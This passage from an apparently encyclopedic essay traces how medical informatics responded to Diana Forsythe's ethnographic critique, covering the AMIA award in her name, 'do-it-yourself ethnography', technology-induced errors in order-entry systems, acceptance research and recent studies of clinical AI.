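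The migraine case strongly supports Forsythe's account of how assumptions get into a design. The team held mistaken beliefs about users, specialists confirmed them, and fieldwork exposed them before the program was finished. The case offers no such support for the claim that these assumptions cause disuse. All 16 people who tested the system liked it, even though, if Forsythe was right, it still favored the physician's viewpoint. A short trial with an interviewer present is not the same as years of ordinary use, but it suggests that a design can retain a major assumption without putting users off. A program that favors the physician's viewpoint also seems, if anything, less likely to offend physicians, so this assumption is a poor explanation for their disuse of other systems.

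## How medical informatics responded

People who built medical informatics systems worked with Forsythe, the field's conferences published her papers, and its main American society named a prize after her. Over the same decades, the field became more interested in how clinicians work. Other people and events also contributed to this change, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to her.

### A prize and its winners

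Before "Blaming the User" appeared, Forsythe had written with Buchanan about the pitfalls of knowledge acquisition (1989) and about evaluation (1991). In 1995 she, Mark Musen and two other researchers published a new approach to identifying what information people need in critical care. Builders who knew her criticisms were willing to co-author papers with her, which counts for more than a citation, but they did not necessarily accept her whole argument. After years of collaboration on the migraine system, its builders still defended the physician's viewpoint that she objected to.

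The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) gives the Diana Forsythe Award each year to a peer-reviewed paper that best reflects the spirit of her work where informatics meets the social sciences, according to the award's page on AMIA's website. A subcommittee of AMIA's awards committee and its People and Organizational Issues Working Group chooses the winner, who receives a cash prize. The first winner listed is Carl May's article on how people resist and promote telepsychiatry, in 2001, the year Forsythe's collected papers came out.

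Several winning papers took up concerns close to Forsythe's own. The 2002 prize went to a study of the questions people ask in a surgical intensive care unit, and the 2003 prize to Joel Novek's account of why an automated drug distribution system went back to its manufacturer. Lara Varpio and colleagues won in 2016 for a study of how electronic records make it harder to build up a patient's story. Judging by their titles, most of the winning papers are about the places where people use systems, and hardly any are about the laboratories where people design them. Some appeared in journals such as *Human Relations* and *Sociology of Health & Illness*, so AMIA was partly honoring work from outside its own field.

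Anthropologists took up the part of Forsythe's work that the prize has mostly not covered. In his Johns Hopkins University dissertation, *Investigating Possibilities and Probabilities of Biomedical Informatics (BMI)*, Sappington (2014) says her studies of informatics laboratories led him to the problems of how people design informatics systems and introduce them into medicine.

### "Do-it-yourself ethnography"

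Forsythe was not especially pleased with how informaticians took up her advice. Kaplan, Lau and colleagues announced a conference panel at which she would draw on nine years in laboratories where "well-known medical informatics developers turned ethnographers". She planned to describe the misconceptions behind what the announcement called do-it-yourself ethnography. She set out her objections in two essays that became chapters 9 and 10 of her book, one of them titled "Medical Informatics Appropriates Ethnography".

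The other essay, Forsythe's *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense* (1999), appeared two years after her death. It starts from a paradox. Ethnography looks and sounds easy, so people without training try it, and they tend to leave out steps that anthropologists consider important. She described six misconceptions that she had met among scientists:

1. Anyone can do ethnography, because it only takes common sense.
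2. Insiders are qualified to study their own workplace.
3. Ethnographers do not fix their study design in advance, so they have no systematic method.
4. Fieldwork means chatting with people and reporting what they say.
5. To find out what people do, just ask them.
6. Patterns of behavior are simply out there, and an observer only has to look and listen.

On this account, the analysis gets lost. Common sense is what the members of a group share, and an ethnographer is supposed to notice it and question it. A physician who spends a week observing colleagues can record accurate details and still keep every assumption, because the colleagues hold the same ones. The neurologists in the migraine project had been insiders too, and they had confirmed both of the team's mistaken expectations about patients. Forsythe called ethnography "invisible work" because an onlooker sees someone standing around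 and talking to people, but not the comparing and doubting that turns the notes into findings. She thought studies based on the six misconceptions were likely to be "superficial and unreliable".

Still, the informaticians have a reasonable case. Trained anthropologists are scarce and their fieldwork is slow, while projects have budgets and deadlines. Many of the problems with early systems, such as doctors queuing for a terminal, were also obvious without specialist training. Designers mostly want a fuller and more accurate picture of the work, and may not care whether it was produced the way social scientists recommend. In the 1990s, some ethnographers who worked with designers used a shorter form of fieldwork themselves, which they called "quick and dirty".

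Forsythe based her argument on real cases she had come across. They illustrate how amateur fieldwork can fail, but not how often it does or whether it is worse than no fieldwork at all. A fair test would send trained and untrained observers to the same clinic and compare the resulting systems. Forsythe had a professional stake in the answer to this question too.

Her worry did find support in neighboring fields. Dourish, who had shared the 2002 Forsythe award, observed in *Implications for Design* (2006) that researchers in human–computer interaction often treat ethnography as a way to generate system requirements. They then judge a study by the design advice at its end, which he doubted was the best measure. Forsythe might have agreed, since fieldwork that shows a team is solving the wrong problem may yield no requirements at all.

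### From unused systems to harmful ones

Once a hospital made an order-entry system its way of prescribing drugs, doctors could not ignore it as easily as they could MYCIN. As these systems spread, researchers began to worry about the harm they could do in use.

In *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), Joan Ash, Marc Berg and Enrico Coiera, who had been doing separate qualitative studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, described errors that patient care systems seemed to encourage. Some errors arose when people entered or retrieved information, such as by clicking on the item next to the one they wanted. Others arose in communication, because the software was designed as if clinical work were a tidy sequence of steps, when it was full of interruptions and informal arrangements. This is close to Forsythe's claim that systems rest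 on generalized beliefs about work, although the consequence here is an error in patient care.

*Studying technology use as social practice* (Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst, 2011) describes a more alarming case. Han and colleagues set out to show that order entry would reduce deaths in a hospital that took very sick children, many of them emergency transfers, but mortality rose from 2.80% to 6.57% after the system arrived. Before the change, a doctor in the intensive care unit could order critical drugs after radio contact with the transport team, and a nurse prepared them before the child arrived. With the new system, nobody could enter an order until the child had arrived and the hospital had completed the registration. Each order then took about ten clicks and one to two minutes, compared with a few seconds on paper.

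Han and colleagues compared deaths before and after the change, so they could not exclude other causes for the rise. The delays also came partly from a hospital policy, which the hospital later corrected, and partly from overloaded wireless connections. But the software's designers had missed how several people worked together to prepare for one patient, even though the manufacturer had tested it extensively before release. Forsythe had said that builders would miss this kind of local arrangement if they stayed away from the workplace.

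*Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, a 2025 article, dates the gradual recognition of "technology-induced error" to 2005. The term covers medical errors that arise from a technology's design and development, but also from its implementation, customization and interaction with new work processes. Builders' work is therefore one of several sources of such errors. The article also points to a source of the interest in safety outside anthropology, the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err is Human* (2000), which drew attention to estimates that medical errors had killed 98,000 Americans.

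Other social scientists made similar arguments. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst trace ethnographic studies of computers at work mainly to Lucy Suchman, who argued that people respond to the situation in front of them rather than carry out plans. Much like Forsythe, they attribute the failures of medical systems partly to the philosophy behind informatics research, in which a technology has a measurable effect that should recur wherever it is installed. Their earlier review of research on electronic patient records found 12 purely ethnographic studies and 23 more with an ethnographic component, compared with 21 systematic reviews of experimental work, which covered more than 2,000 studies.

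They also report Berg's argument, which in effect amends Forsythe's position. Berg thought that researchers, who had grown used to lamenting the gap between messy clinical reality and the clean categories of a computer record, had come to oppose the formal and the informal too rigidly. He argued that a formal tool can improve a workplace as long as skilled people keep bridging the gap between its categories and the situation in front of them. Forsythe's distinction between two kinds of knowledge helps show what a program omits, but it is less help in explaining why some programs that omit a great deal are still useful.

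### Acceptance and compliance

The older way of talking about users persisted. In a 1997 editorial, Robert Braude likened users' acceptance of systems to patients' acceptance of treatment. The comparison can support opposite conclusions. If the drug is right and the patient doesn't take it, the obvious remedy is to change the patient's behavior, and by analogy a hospital should change its doctors' behavior. But patients also stop taking drugs that make them ill or that they can't fit into their day, and a sensible physician then changes the prescription. Hussain and colleagues draw the comparison in this second way, suggesting that qualitative studies of clinicians' "noncompliance" and patients' "nonadherence" can show institutions how to adapt.

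Two decades after the editorial, *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* still framed the problem as user acceptance. The review warned that users who don't accept a technology could endanger patients, and it discussed "reactance", an unpleasant state in which people resist advice to protect their autonomy. This resembles the 1970s picture of the threatened doctor. Yet the review mostly proposed changes to the systems. It recommended that builders involve physicians early, test prototypes with them, and show how a program reached its advice.

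The 14 studies in that review also illustrate how much the answer depends on the method. In the eleven that used interviews, focus groups or similar methods, users often had specific complaints, such as excessive alerts. The other three used a standard questionnaire based on the technology acceptance model, which asks people to rate a system's usefulness, its ease of use and their intention to use it. The ratings were fairly favorable. Eight pediatricians rated their intention to use one system at 5.71 out of 7, and eight family physicians rated theirs for another at 4.88 out of 5. In the third study, 39 family physicians rated usefulness at only 4.00 out of 7 but their intention to use the system at 5.91. The studies concerned different systems, so the questionnaire may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a researcher with only these scores would learn little about how doctors were supposed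 to handle the extra alerts.

Such questionnaires, which Forsythe distrusted, remain popular. Kushniruk and Kaufman (2025), in *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, surveyed research from 2022 and 2023 and found that many studies still used the technology acceptance model and similar scales. They also found many studies that involved users in design and a continuing move from the laboratory to real workplaces, both of which Forsythe would have welcomed.

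### What the leading journal published

Hussain and colleagues provide the best measure of the change. They went through AMIA's journal, known as JAMIA, from its first year, 1994, to 2019. Of 3,791 articles, 158 were mainly qualitative, or 4.2%, and the proportion rose over time. They sorted the 158 by their main purpose:

| Purpose of the study | Articles |
|---|---|
| Describe how people use an established technology | 43 |
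| Understand users' needs and work before building | 41 |
| Evaluate a system before its deployment | 29 |
| Learn lessons from a deployment | 26 |
| Assess a system's impact | 8 |
| Analyze how technology is developed | 6 |
| Define concepts, courses or policies | 5 |

The 41 studies of needs are literally what Forsythe had asked for, research on users' work before anyone writes the software, and their number grew steadily after 2011. Six articles in 26 years examined her own subject, the way builders work. For one of the six, Ratwani and colleagues interviewed staff at companies that sell electronic records about how they took users into account. The interviews were useful, though Forsythe would presumably have wanted to watch the staff at work as well.

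The figures on method support some of her complaints about borrowed ethnography. Of the articles, 111 used interviews and only 64 used observation. Sixty-six cited no method of analysis, and only one cited an anthropological source for its method. Hussain and colleagues were surprised to find only two ethnographic works. Authors may analyze their notes carefully without citing anybody, so the 66 are not necessarily all examples of the problem she described.

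The review covers only JAMIA, and other informatics journals published kinds of ethnographic work that were rare there. It also leaves out critical essays, the form in which Forsythe made much of her argument. Because JAMIA began in 1994, the review has no baseline from the years when she was observing the builders of expert systems.

Hussain and colleagues are also among the few who respond to her directly. They call on researchers and funders to "continue her legacy" by studying the people who shape medical software, including vendors, administrators, policy makers and informatics researchers. Their reasons go somewhat beyond hers. A federal program that paid American hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records also required usability inspections. But John Halamka, who co-chaired the committee on its technical standards, said policy makers had put data collection first, which left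 clinicians with repetitive data entry of little value. Software developers would have had to include this data entry even if they understood the ward perfectly.

### Artificial intelligence again

Many newer decision-support systems use machine learning, including language models. Kushniruk and Kaufman found a rapidly increasing number of articles on the human side of medical AI, including barriers to adoption and fitting the programs into clinical routines. But many studies of home-care devices, particularly those from computer science and engineering, still looked at the device more or less in isolation from the home.

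Clinicians' lack of trust and faults in the design may not be separate causes of disuse, though people who explain disuse today often have to choose between them. *Conversational AI in Hereditary Cancer Care* (2026) draws on workshops about design requirements for an AI system, in which usability appeared to stand in for trust in the institution. Transparent design and clear signals for passing the user to a human professional strengthened confidence that the system was keeping to its proper role. If this holds more widely, the design could still be the cause when a survey finds low trust among doctors. Clinicians were not observed using or rejecting a finished system in the workshops, so the findings are a reason to read such surveys with care, but they cannot be used to estimate how often either cause operates.

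The 2018 review makes the related suggestion that users might not accept decision-support systems because the systems do not show how they reach their conclusions. That is plausible for a program that learns from data, but MYCIN's history suggests that explanations alone are unlikely to be enough to get users to accept a system.

Attitudes among the people who run hospital systems seem to be shifting. *Clinical Informatics Team Members' Perspectives on Health Information Technology Safety* (2024) reports interviews with staff who had recently been trained in the subject. One said that the fault did not always lie with the person or always with the system, and could be a combination. Another admitted that before the training they had "never clued into how much the design can really impact" the user's experience. Jabin, Pan and Nilsson (2024), in *Characterizing patient details-related challenges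 from health information technology-related incident reports*, studied 95 reports from Swedish healthcare and took the firmer view that it is not appropriate to blame end users without extensive evidence.

Current research on medical AI does cite Forsythe. The library record for Forsythe's 1999 essay lists 128 works that cite it, including a 2025 study by Hubert Zając and colleagues of radiologists' practices and how AI might support them. Yunan Chen, who co-wrote that study, also worked on the JAMIA review, so that citation may reflect a small circle of readers more than a general rediscovery. The list also includes articles in JAMIA and *Applied Clinical Informatics*, and studies of management accounting, library users and energy research in Norway.
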